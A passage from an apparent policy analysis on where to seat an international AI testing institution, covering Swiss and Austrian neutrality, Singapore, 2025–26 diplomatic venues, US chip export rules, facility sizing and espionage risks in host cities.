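The OSCE's seat in Vienna let Russian diplomats keep attending the Permanent Council throughout the war, partly because of Austria's obligations as host. Austria also hosted the December 2025 ministers' meeting, which would normally have taken place in Finland. This spared the Finns an argument over whether to invite Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov. Lavrov did not attend, and Russia sent a deputy minister.

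Not every part of the OSCE needed a neutral host city to keep its access. Its election-monitoring office, ODIHR, kept observing elections from Warsaw, the capital of one of Ukraine's strongest supporters. Russia's stated complaints were about the office's political activity and its handling of money, and moving it to Vienna would not have addressed them.

Access also did not make Vienna the place where the rivals bargained. Two days before the December 2025 meeting opened, Donald Trump's envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, discussed a peace proposal for Ukraine with Vladimir Putin in the Kremlin. They then met Ukrainian officials in Miami. The OSCE's leaders told the ministers in Vienna that the organization was ready to monitor a ceasefire if the two sides agreed on one, but a new mission would again need Russia's consent.

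## Do rival powers still treat Switzerland, Austria and Singapore as neutral?

Since 2022 Russian officials have insisted that Switzerland is no longer neutral, but they have kept going there when they had a reason to. Russia's dealings with the Swiss chair of the OSCE fit this pattern. Whether rivals send delegations to a host is therefore better evidence of its standing than what they say about it.

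### Switzerland's sanctions on Russia

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the Swiss government at first only tried to stop companies from using Switzerland to evade European Union sanctions. It had done the same after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The EU's ambassador urged the government to show courage, and Wendy Sherman, the American deputy secretary of state, contacted the foreign ministry's top official directly, according to Année Politique Suisse, a chronicle of Swiss politics. On 28 February the government adopted the EU's trade and financial sanctions with immediate effect.

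The Swiss government holds that the law of neutrality neither requires nor forbids sanctions. According to the FDFA's *Neutralität und Sanktionen* (2026), the duty to treat belligerents equally applies only to goods that affect a country's ability to fight. During the Kosovo conflict of 1998–99, Switzerland stayed out of the EU's oil embargo against Yugoslavia because the Yugoslav army depended on imported oil. In a war between the United States and China, Switzerland could therefore freeze Chinese bank accounts without breaching neutrality law, but it probably could not block AI chip exports to China without also blocking them to the United States.

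The duty of equal treatment also explains why Switzerland disappointed Ukraine's allies over weapons. Governments that buy Swiss arms generally promise not to pass them on without Swiss permission. In 2022 Switzerland refused to let Germany give Ukraine about 12,400 rounds of Swiss-made anti-aircraft ammunition and turned down a Danish request to send armoured vehicles. In June 2023 it blocked the sale of 96 old Leopard 1 tanks that the state-owned arms company RUAG was storing in Italy. Parliament voted in December 2025 to loosen the re-export rules for future sales. A Swiss export control official acknowledged in the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality initiative* (2026) that European customers still have doubts about Switzerland as a supplier.

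### Why Moscow rejects the Swiss argument

The arms refusals did little to convince Russia that Switzerland is neutral. In April 2024 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called it an "openly hostile country" that was unsuitable for talks on Ukraine, Swissinfo reported. His spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, has argued that "in legal terms, 'flexible neutrality' means no neutrality at all", according to The Citizen's *Swiss to vote on whether to tighten neutrality* (2026). TASS's *Switzerland not up to 'honest broker' role in conflict settlement* reports that she also objected to an agreement that let NATO open an office in Geneva.

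Switzerland has the better legal case, because the 1907 convention covers troops, territory and arms, not bank accounts. Russia's complaint has more force against the Swiss policy of neutrality. That policy is supposed to make the country predictable, but Switzerland declined to adopt the EU's sanctions in 2014 and then adopted them in 2022.

Moscow applies its standard selectively. Turkey belongs to NATO, and a Turkish company has sold armed drones to Ukraine, but Russia has repeatedly negotiated in Istanbul. Turkey has not joined the sanctions on Russia, and that evidently matters more to Moscow than its NATO membership.

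In June 2024 Switzerland hosted a summit on peace in Ukraine at the Bürgenstock resort. About ninety countries attended. The Swiss did not invite Russia, which had said it was not interested. China stayed away because it wanted a conference that both Russia and Ukraine accepted. India and South Africa attended but did not sign the final statement. The summit gave Ukraine diplomatic support, but a host that invites only one side of a war can't claim to be mediating. China objected to the guest list, not to Switzerland, which suggests that a neutral host won't attract Beijing to a meeting whose membership it considers one-sided.

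### The referendum of September 2026

Opponents of the sanctions collected nearly 130,000 signatures for a popular initiative, a proposal to amend the constitution that goes to a national vote. Its best-known supporter was Christoph Blocher, a former minister from the right-wing Swiss People's Party. The initiative would have declared Swiss neutrality "perpetual and armed" and banned cooperation with military alliances unless an attack on Switzerland was under way or in preparation. It would also have banned sanctions against countries at war, except UN sanctions. The lower house of parliament opposed it by 128 votes to 60, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament rejects neutrality initiative*.

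Both campaigns appealed to Switzerland's good offices. According to Demokratis, a Swiss website on legislation, the initiative's sponsors believed that strict neutrality would strengthen those good offices because rivals would know in advance that Switzerland would treat them equally. Blocher pointed out that Russia now regarded the country as a party to the conflict.

The government replied that neutrality makes good offices easier but is not a precondition for them. The FDFA's *Neutralité et bons offices* (2026) cites the United States, Norway, Qatar and Pakistan as states that offer good offices without being legally neutral. Volt Switzerland, a party that opposed the proposal, adds in its briefing *Neutrality initiative* that the parties to a conflict choose their mediator, whatever the mediator's constitution says. PeaceWomen Across the Globe (2026), a peace organisation, argued that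 Switzerland, as the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, would lose credibility if it did nothing when a state gravely violated them.

The record of interested brokers in the Iran war supports the government's position. But Blocher was right that the sanctions turned Russia against Switzerland. The initiative would also have assured China that Switzerland could not join American or European sanctions in a war over Taiwan, and China could have vetoed any UN sanctions. The assurance would have been worth much less in peacetime, because the ban covered only sanctions against states at war. The government could still have joined a peacetime technology embargo against China.

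On 27 September 2026, 70.15 per cent of voters rejected the initiative. Every canton voted no, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026). The foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said the result was "not a vote against neutrality", according to the Swiss FDFA. An annual survey cited by Volt Switzerland supports his claim. In January 2026, 85 per cent of respondents wanted to keep neutrality, though 54 per cent thought it protected the country from international conflicts, the lowest share the survey had recorded.

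The result shows that most voters will let their government decide on sanctions case by case, but it is weaker evidence of their views on good offices, because other motives were involved. Doubts about the people behind the initiative contributed to its defeat, according to Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from the rejection of the neutrality initiative*. According to the University of St. Gallen, the Russian state broadcaster RT had urged a yes vote in a commentary under an invented Swiss name. An interview with the pollster Urs Bieri was headlined *‘Russia’s attempt to exert influence did not go down well’* (Rigendinger 2026).

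Swiss voters also cannot decide how other governments see their country. *Swiss vote down neutrality measures* (Ruberry, 2026) described the result as a boost to NATO's efforts to counter Moscow, and Russian officials could easily agree. Xinhua's report was much milder and mostly relayed comments from Cassis and Swiss newspapers. That is only a small sign of China's attitude, but it fits with Beijing's conduct. In August 2026, a month before the vote, China and Switzerland finished negotiating an update to their free trade agreement, according to the FDFA's *All news*.

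### Austria, Finland and Sweden

Austria has less freedom over sanctions than Switzerland. It joined the EU in 1995 and changed its constitution to take part in the common foreign policy, including economic sanctions. It has therefore applied the EU's measures against Russia. These sanctions need unanimity, so an Austrian government could veto them, but once they are in force it can't stay out as Switzerland did in 2014. Austria has not sent Ukraine weapons, and it abstained when the EU decided to pay for arms from a joint fund.

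This makes Vienna a slightly riskier seat than Geneva for a body that includes China. If the EU imposed broad sanctions on China, Austria would have to apply them, while Switzerland could choose whether to. Exceptions for international organizations would probably let Chinese delegates in, as they did Russian parliamentarians at the OSCE, but paying Chinese suppliers or importing Chinese equipment might become difficult.

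Wintersteiner (2025), an Austrian advocate of neutrality, argues that Austria has been an uninteresting target because it belongs to no alliance and hosts the UN, but concedes that neutrality can't give absolute protection. His claim is hard to test, since NATO members surround most of Austria and may protect it as much as neutrality does. In August 2025 Austria's chancellor, Christian Stocker, offered Vienna for a meeting between Putin and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, but no such meeting followed.

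Finland and Sweden gave up military non-alignment by applying to NATO together in May 2022. Finland joined in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024. Sweden had stayed out of wars for two centuries, and Finland had hosted both the 1975 conference that led to the OSCE and a 2018 summit between Donald Trump and Putin. Both countries joined within two years of applying, a short time compared with the life of an international organization. A headquarters agreement can oblige a host to admit delegates, but it would not normally stop the host from joining an alliance.

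Sweden has remained useful as a host and intermediary since joining NATO. American and Chinese trade negotiators met in Stockholm in July 2025, and Sweden has continued to represent the United States in North Korea. Finland has also joined NATO, however, and Helsinki is now a much less likely venue for a meeting between American and Russian presidents.

### Singapore between Washington and Beijing

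Singapore also sanctioned Russia in 2022. It banned exports of military goods and of some electronics, computers and telecommunications equipment, and barred its financial institutions from dealing with four Russian banks. It did so without a UN decision, which was very unusual for Singapore. Russia put it on a list of "unfriendly" states. Singapore's leaders argued that a small country cannot accept a larger state invading its neighbour. By that reasoning, Singapore might also sanction China over an invasion, though the economic cost would be far higher.

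Singapore has close but different ties with the United States and China. American warships and aircraft use its bases under an agreement that runs until 2035, while China is its largest trading partner and holds military exercises with it. American and Chinese defence ministers often meet at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual conference of defence ministers in Singapore, but not every year. In 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, attended but his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, did not.

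American and Chinese AI companies have been expanding in Singapore. OpenAI opened a regional office there in 2024 and in May 2026 made a commitment of 300 million Singapore dollars that includes its first applied AI laboratory outside the United States, according to *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026). Google DeepMind has set up a laboratory there, and Anthropic has advertised jobs. Tencent has increased its investment, and Chinese companies offer researchers with doctorates salaries of up to $273,000. These companies mostly want Asian customers and engineers, so their presence is better evidence of Singapore's commercial appeal than of political trust.

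Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to the American company Meta for $2 billion. In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the companies to unwind the sale. Sebastian Wiendieck, a lawyer who works on China, said the regulators had "looked straight through" the Singapore company to the technology's Chinese origin. Ang reports that in June the US government barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's Mythos model, which could leave Singapore without access to the best American systems.

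So a Singapore address doesn't exempt a company from either government's controls. An international testing body would have immunities that Manus lacked, and Singapore could protect anything that reached the body's premises. But developers in both countries would still need their own government's permission to send a model there.

### Where rivals met in 2025 and 2026

The main talks of these two years suggest that legal neutrality is a minor consideration.

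| Rivals | Main venues outside their own countries | Permanently neutral hosts |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, on trade in 2025 | Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid, Kuala Lumpur | Switzerland |
| United States and Russia | Riyadh, Istanbul | None |
| Russia and Ukraine, direct talks in 2025 | Istanbul | None |
| Russia, Ukraine and the United States, in 2026 | Abu Dhabi, Geneva | Switzerland |
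| United States and Iran | Muscat, Rome, Geneva, Islamabad, the Bürgenstock | Switzerland |

Vienna kept its permanent organizations, and Singapore its conferences, but neither appears in the table.

Russia's choice of venues for talks with Ukraine was the most revealing. In May 2025, after the two countries had held a first round in Istanbul, an American envoy suggested Geneva for the second. A source told the Russian state news agency TASS that Switzerland had lost its neutrality and that Geneva "cannot be a venue now" (*Geneva not to be venue for second round of Russia-Ukraine negotiations*). The next two rounds took place in Istanbul, and two rounds with American mediators followed in Abu Dhabi in early 2026.

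Russia nevertheless sent a delegation to Geneva for talks with Ukraine and the United States on 17 and 18 February 2026. Washington had pushed for the city, according to Kyiv Post's *Geneva Venue Signals Western Shift as Russia-Ukraine Talks Return from Middle East*. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, attributed the choice to the three delegations' schedules (TASS, *Kremlin explains why Geneva was chosen to host next round of talks*). His explanation is plausible because the American envoys were also meeting Iranian officials in Geneva that week. Two days after the talks, Russia's ambassador in Bern repeated that Switzerland was not neutral (TASS, *Russia still views Switzerland as not neutral*).

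The Geneva round ended without significant progress, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) linked to Russia's demands rather than the venue. The next three-way talks returned to Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, according to Al-Monitor's *Kremlin confirms trilateral Ukraine peace talks in Abu Dhabi next week* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Russia and Ukraine Hold New Round of U.S.-Mediated Peace Talks* (2026) reported low expectations there too. Russia's objection to Switzerland therefore looks like a strong preference that Russia will set aside when Washington wants something else.

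Some of Russia's objections are practical. JAMnews' *Galuzin calls for Geneva talks to move from Switzerland* reports that Russian diplomats want to move long-running talks on Georgia out of Geneva, partly because sanctions ended direct flights from Moscow. Putin has also been under an International Criminal Court arrest warrant since 2023, and Switzerland and Austria are members of the court, while Turkey, the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Singapore are not. In August 2025 Cassis said that Switzerland would give Putin immunity if he came for a peace conference. An AI institution could face the same difficulty if a leader or senior officer under a warrant had to attend in person.

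Iran and the United States have been much more willing to use Switzerland. On 21 June 2026 their delegations met at the Bürgenstock, the resort that hosted a 2024 summit neither Russia nor China attended. Pakistan and Qatar mediated, while Switzerland provided what the FDFA's *Memorandum of Understanding between the USA and Iran* (2026) calls "a discreet and reliable setting". According to Swissinfo's *Why does Switzerland host peace talks?*, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund owns the resort, and Qatar paid for the venue while Switzerland paid for security. Bloomberg Government's *US and Iran Make ‘Progress’ in Talks, Aim to Keep Hormuz Open* (2026) reported that the two sides set up a mechanism for technical talks.

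Whether a host is acceptable therefore depends on which rivals are involved. For a body that serves the United States and China, Switzerland's quarrel with Russia is a minor problem. China chose Geneva for trade talks in May 2025 and held later rounds in three NATO capitals, so at present it does not seem to need a neutral host. But Switzerland had not imposed broad sanctions on China at the time. If China attacked Taiwan, the Swiss government would have to decide whether to join sanctions, as it did in February 2022, probably under the same American and European pressure. China might then stop treating Switzerland as neutral, as Russia did, just when an AI safety institution most needed a host that both sides accepted.

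### Pressure on the hosts

Hosting a great power's talks does not protect a country from that power. In August 2025, less than three months after Geneva hosted American and Chinese trade negotiators, the United States imposed a 39 per cent tariff on Swiss goods. The Swiss president, Karin Keller-Sutter, flew to Washington but left without a deal. In November the two governments agreed to cut the rate to 15 per cent, and Swiss companies promised to invest $200 billion in the United States.

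Trump's complaint was about the trade deficit, so he was not trying to influence Switzerland as a host. Still, a government that had just conceded so much for lower tariffs might hesitate to defy Washington over visas for Chinese inspectors, for example. Switzerland's refusal of the two American overflight requests during the Iran war, only four months after the tariff deal, is some evidence against this worry. But Switzerland could cite the law of neutrality then, whereas in a peacetime dispute over an AI laboratory it could cite only the headquarters agreement.

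China can apply pressure too. In November 2016, customs officers in Hong Kong seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from exercises in Taiwan, and Singapore waited two months to get them back. The United States and China could promise in an institution's founding agreement not to punish the host for decisions it takes as host. The promise would be worth having but hard to enforce, because a government can always give another reason for imposing a tariff or holding up a shipment.

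## Can a neutral state obtain the chips that an AI testing facility needs?

Tariffs and delayed shipments hurt a whole country, but a great power could target a testing facility more narrowly by withholding chips. No neutral state makes the chips the facility would need. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips that run leading AI models, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. A neutral host can buy them only on terms that the US government sets.

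### How American export law reaches a third country

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,978 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,978 × 8, or 15,824. The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800. Whether a chip above that level needs a licence depends on its destination, user and intended use.

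American export controls apply to an H100 shipped from Taiwan to Switzerland, even if it never enters the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to foreign goods made with certain American technology, software or equipment, which TSMC uses to make its chips. BIS has kept this rule in force for advanced chips worldwide, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The controls still apply after a chip is sold, so a laboratory in Geneva might need American permission to transfer its servers to a nearby laboratory.

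American law also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in California or Geneva, which matters for an institution with staff from several countries. BIS left such sharing out of the chip controls it introduced in 2022, and testers don't need to know how chips are made. But if the US government put export controls on the weights of advanced models, as it planned to in 2025, an American tester might need a licence to show them to a Chinese colleague.

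### The cap of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen favoured countries could buy chips with few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none. Every other country would get a national quota. Switzerland, Austria and Singapore were in this middle group, according to a list published by the law firm Perkins Coie. Membership of the favoured group did not depend on military alliances, since it included neutral Ireland but not Poland, a NATO member.

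Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the quota as 790 million TPP per country. For H100s that works out as follows:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 chips

A government could double its chip quota by aligning its export controls and technology security with those of the United States, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A neutral host that did so would have got more chips but become less acceptable to China.

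The quota would hardly have affected a testing facility. Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips a year per customer did not count towards it, and a modest facility needs fewer than that. After protests from the chip industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The formal repeal came only in November 2026, as part of a new rule.

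### The rules in December 2026

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after its release. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States don't need the licence for their own data centres there if the exporter reports the shipments. Exports to the Gulf states and Pakistan also need licences, under older controls that the rule restored.

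| Possible host | Group under the 2025 rule | Licence needed because of location, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, Austria | Middle | No |
| Norway | Favoured | No |
| Singapore | Middle | Yes, unless the user is an American company |
| Qatar, Oman, United Arab Emirates | Middle | Yes |

Geneva and Vienna now have a clear advantage over Singapore, but it may not last. The commerce secretary can add any country to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens import restrictions and a lower status under American export law for countries that tolerate evasion.

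The other main part of the rule applies everywhere, including Switzerland. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power (equivalent to 758 H100s) to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China. Several data centres count as one if their owner has linked them to share work. The requirement also covers chips already abroad if their owner starts serving Chinese customers on this scale. BIS decides applications case by case.

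This reversed much of an earlier US position. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they could not buy.

Although an international testing body in Geneva would not be a Chinese company, a cautious supplier might wonder whether it was providing computing power "for" a Chinese developer if it tested that developer's model. Suppliers must also investigate whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls their customer, which would be a difficult question if Beijing had paid for half of the facility. The drafters were presumably thinking of commercial cloud companies, so BIS might well grant a licence or decide that none was necessary. The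 founders would need BIS's decision in writing before ordering any chips.

A host that helped to enforce the rule would also annoy China. The Chinese foreign ministry called the restrictions "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to the Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

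### A modest testing facility

Suppose a facility has to run one frontier model on its own premises and sometimes train it further. Testers do this to remove the model's safeguards, or to find out whether a small amount of training brings out a dangerous ability that ordinary questions miss.

Leading companies do not publish the size of their models, so the example assumes a model with 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, stored at one byte each. It uses H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each and usually come in servers of eight.

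| Task | Further assumptions | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Store one copy of the model | 2,000 gigabytes of weights | 25 |
| Run one copy | Spare memory for long tasks, in eight full servers | 64 |
| Run four copies at once | Several teams testing in parallel | 256 |
| Train the whole model further | 16 bytes per parameter, plus working memory | 512 |
| **Total** | Running and training at the same time | **768** |

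Memory determines the size of the training cluster, because training requires storing several extra numbers for every parameter. The 512 chips have about 41,000 gigabytes of memory, and the model and these extra numbers take up 32,000.

Speed is less of a problem. By a common estimate, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. If the model uses 200 billion and the testers train it on 10 billion tokens, they need 6 × 200 billion × 10 billion operations, or 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup>. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its maximum at 16-bit precision, 512 chips finish in roughly 16 hours.

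A rich country could easily afford the equipment and electricity for a facility with 96 H100 servers. At an assumed $300,000 each, the servers cost $29 million, and networking, storage and spares might add a third, for a total of $38 million. Each server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. With another 30 per cent for cooling, the facility would need about 1.3 megawatts, and at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity would cost some $1.7 million a year. If the facility replaced everything after four years, it would spend around $11 million a year on equipment and electricity, before paying for staff, buildings or security. That is nearly twice what Switzerland plans to spend on its 2027 AI summit.

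The total depends heavily on the assumptions. Testers might need only 128 chips instead of 512 if they used a common shortcut, training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original weights unchanged. But they could then miss abilities that full training would bring out. A model five times larger would need roughly 3,800 chips. Buying a newer chip, such as Nvidia's B200, would reduce the number needed by more than half but leave the total TPP about the same, because it has about 2.3 times as much memory and processing performance.

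A cluster of 768 H100s has 12.15 million TPP, which happens to be slightly above the American threshold for serving Chinese companies. A facility that used all its chips on one Chinese model would need two fewer servers to stay below the threshold.

### What Switzerland and Singapore already have

Switzerland has many more chips than this in a single building. Alps, the supercomputer that ETH Zurich's computing centre runs in Lugano, has 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each with about the processing performance of an H100. The example facility would need 7 per cent of these chips. In 2025 Swiss researchers used Alps to train Apertus, an open language model, so the country has engineers who know how to run a machine of this kind. But Apertus has 70 billion parameters, far fewer than the model in the example.

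Alps could host a pilot project soon, but scientists from many fields use it, and a tester could not easily run a secret model on a shared machine. Its chips also remain under American law, although they have been in Switzerland for years. The operator would need a licence to use more than the threshold amount to serve Chinese companies.

Singapore's publicly funded capacity is smaller. ASPIRE 2A+, the main AI system at its national supercomputing centre, has 320 H100s, less than half of what the example needs. Private data centres have many more. According to *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026), Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's worldwide sales in 2025 statistics, but customers there used only 1 per cent of the chips. Most of the rest went directly to other countries. Even 1 per cent would have been worth more than a billion dollars a year, so 768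 chips would not be hard to find in Singapore. The difficulty would be getting Washington's permission to use them for an institution with Chinese members.

### Diverted servers in Singapore

Washington's suspicion of Singapore has some basis. In February 2025, after an anonymous tip, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had passed through the country to Malaysia and perhaps beyond. According to *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026), prosecutors allege that executives of the Aperia group of companies told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that Aperia would use the servers itself. By July 2026 the authorities had charged four people and four companies, seized about S$1 million, and barred the sale of a bungalow worth S$55 million.

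On 13 November prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, over 917 servers that two other companies had bought from Aperia, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). If each server held eight AI chips, the total would be more than 7,300, over nine times the number in the example facility. The authorities have said only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips, and the courts have not yet decided the cases.

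The charges are for lying to suppliers. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, but its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, promised firm action against companies that use Singapore to get around them. In June 2025 the government let BIS officials inspect Megaspeed, a data centre company that Singapore's police were also investigating. Tham reports that after the November rule, Wong offered to help with more American checks, and that the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology.

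Such checks are reasonable for a commercial data centre, but they would be a problem at a neutral institution. The usual headquarters agreement keeps even the host's police out of the building, and China would be unlikely to accept a facility where only American officials could enter and count the chips. The charter could let inspectors from both countries count them together, or have an outside auditor do it. Washington might accept this, since 768 chips in one guarded room are much easier to track than thousands of servers held by trading companies.

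### Who could switch the facility off?

The American government could stop new deliveries immediately, but it would have difficulty shutting down chips that are already running. In July 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible remote shutdown features in a chip it sold to China. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any "kill switch", but China may not believe the denial. Some American legislators also want to require chips to report their location, which would make Chinese officials more suspicious.

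A facility that could not get spare parts would decline gradually. Meta recorded about 220 faults in chips or their memory during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, 768 chips would have some seventy faults a year. Many faults need only a restart, so a stock of spares could keep the facility going for several years. The facility would become outdated sooner, as new models needed more memory than it had and Nvidia's software updates stopped. A six-month break in supply would do little harm, but a five-year break would probably leave the facility unable to test the leading models.

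Renting 768 H100s from a cloud provider around the clock would cost about $17 million a year at $2.50 per chip-hour, so renting is cheaper than owning if the testers need the chips less than about two thirds of the time. But the provider could switch the facility off within minutes. It would probably be American and would then have to obey American sanctions wherever its data centre stood. The International Criminal Court in The Hague faces a similar risk, and its agreement with the Netherlands cannot protect it. After the United States imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in 2025, the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court, but the court still decided to replace Microsoft's office software.

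The host controls the electricity, customs and roads, but a neutral government would gain little from cutting the facility off. It is more likely to do so under US pressure, for example if the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) threatened to put all of Switzerland on the list of diversion risks. Swiss banks, universities and drug companies would then need licences too, and they would lobby their government to give in.

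China has less control over the hardware, but it has considerable control over whether the facility can test Chinese models. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export products containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. It planned to review uses in advanced chips case by case. It suspended the measure a month later as part of a truce with the United States. A deadline for the two countries' minerals deal was close again when BIS issued its November rule, according to *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026). Such controls could raise prices and delay servers for everyone, so they are poorly suited to punishing one small laboratory. Beijing could more easily forbid Chinese developers to send the facility their models, using the technology controls it applied to the sale of Manus.

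### Ways to reduce the dependence

The founding treaty could exempt the institution from export controls, with a standing licence for chips, spare parts and software. This would solve the legal problems in ordinary times, but the licence would last only as long as Washington honoured it. The Soviets hinted at an exemption for IIASA's computers in 1970, without success, and AI chips are far more sensitive today than those computers were. An exemption would work best if the institution received its chips and several years of spares before it began work, because withdrawing the exemption later would then do less damage.

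*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes making access to chips a reward for joining an international system. Under its "Secure Chips Agreement", countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of AI. A well-regulated host such as Switzerland would presumably qualify, but the agreement would not oblige the United States to sell to it. The agreement would also build on existing American controls, which makes it hard to imagine China joining without major changes.

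Both sides could supply chips instead. American models could run on Nvidia servers and Chinese models on servers from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. Neither government could then stop all the testing, and an American supplier would no longer be providing computing power for a Chinese developer. The facility could also run the same freely available model on both systems and investigate any difference in the results.

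But each side would have to trust tests that ran on the other's hardware, and would want to inspect that hardware closely. Using Chinese chips also carries a legal risk. In May 2025 BIS warned companies around the world that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export controls, since Huawei had probably made them with American technology. China answered that anyone who helped to enforce the warning might break Chinese law. A neutral facility would need a written exemption from Washington to use Ascend chips, and might break Chinese law if it refused them on American advice.

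The remaining option is to leave the models in their developers' data centres and send only the results to the neutral host, so the host needs no export licence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this might work with a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The testers' questions and the developer's weights would go into it, and neither side could read the other's. The system would compare the weights with those that customers use, to prove that the developer had not substituted a tamer model.

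Nvidia already sells chips with a version of this feature. However, Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, and the developer's own government would have physical access to the machine. They suggest that physical inspections can often make up for weak technology. But a rival state can turn inspectors away, so testing there might stop within a day if political relations broke down. A facility in Lugano with its own chips could continue to test any model it already had.

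The most realistic design is probably a combination in which the most secret models stay with their developers and a neutral site keeps a few hundred chips. The site would use them to test models whose weights anyone can download, and to check developers' declarations by rerunning samples of training. The best Chinese models are mostly downloadable, so the site could continue testing them even if Beijing stopped cooperating, but it would not have the same access to the leading American models.

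## Can a neutral capital keep AI secrets safe from foreign intelligence services?

Even a modest testing site would hold information that foreign governments want, such as training records, unpublished test results and questions about dangerous subjects. Vienna and Geneva, the obvious host cities, are also among the European cities with the most espionage.

### Why host cities attract spies

An international organization gives foreign governments a good reason to post people to a city. On 1 March 2025 Austria had 8,199 accredited diplomats and other staff, according to the Austrian court of audit's *IKS-Elemente der Spionageprävention im Innenministerium, Verteidigungsministerium und Außenministerium* (2026). Only 1,769 worked at embassies, while about 78 per cent worked for international organizations or for missions to them. Russia can place intelligence officers in its embassy, its mission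 to the UN or its mission to the OSCE, and an officer with diplomatic status risks expulsion but not prison.

The meetings are also valuable intelligence targets. In 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky reported finding spyware at venues of the nuclear talks between Iran and six powers. Swiss prosecutors found infected computers in a Geneva hotel, but suspended their investigation the next year because they could not identify the culprits.

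Legal immunity can also let an institution hide weak security. In July 2019 hackers broke into dozens of UN servers in Geneva and Vienna. Most UN staff learned of it only in January 2020, when the news organization The New Humanitarian published a leaked internal report. The UN's legal status freed it from the disclosure rules that bind companies. An AI institution's charter should therefore require it to tell all its members about a break-in within a few days.

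### Austria's espionage law

Section 256 of the Austrian criminal code punishes anyone who runs or supports a secret intelligence service "to the detriment of the Republic of Austria". The penalty is six months to five years in prison (JUSLINE's *§ 256 StGB Geheimer Nachrichtendienst zum Nachteil Österreichs*). A separate offence covers military intelligence for a foreign power, whoever the victim is, but carries at most two years (JUSLINE's *§ 319 StGB Militärischer Nachrichtendienst für einen fremden Staat*). So a civilian spy who targeted the IAEA could argue that he had not harmed Austria and had committed no espionage offence.

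The military offence also applies to anyone who gathers such intelligence for an international organization. An AI inspectorate in Vienna that collected information on military data centres would want its headquarters agreement to exempt that work from the offence.

Austria's counter-intelligence services told the auditors that prosecutors read section 256 too narrowly and therefore dropped investigations. The Rechnungshof reports that the justice ministry responded in December 2024 with a broader interpretation. The ministry argued that spying on an organization based in Austria could harm the country because it damages Austria's reputation as a safe seat and might drive organizations and jobs away. The courts do not have to follow this reading.

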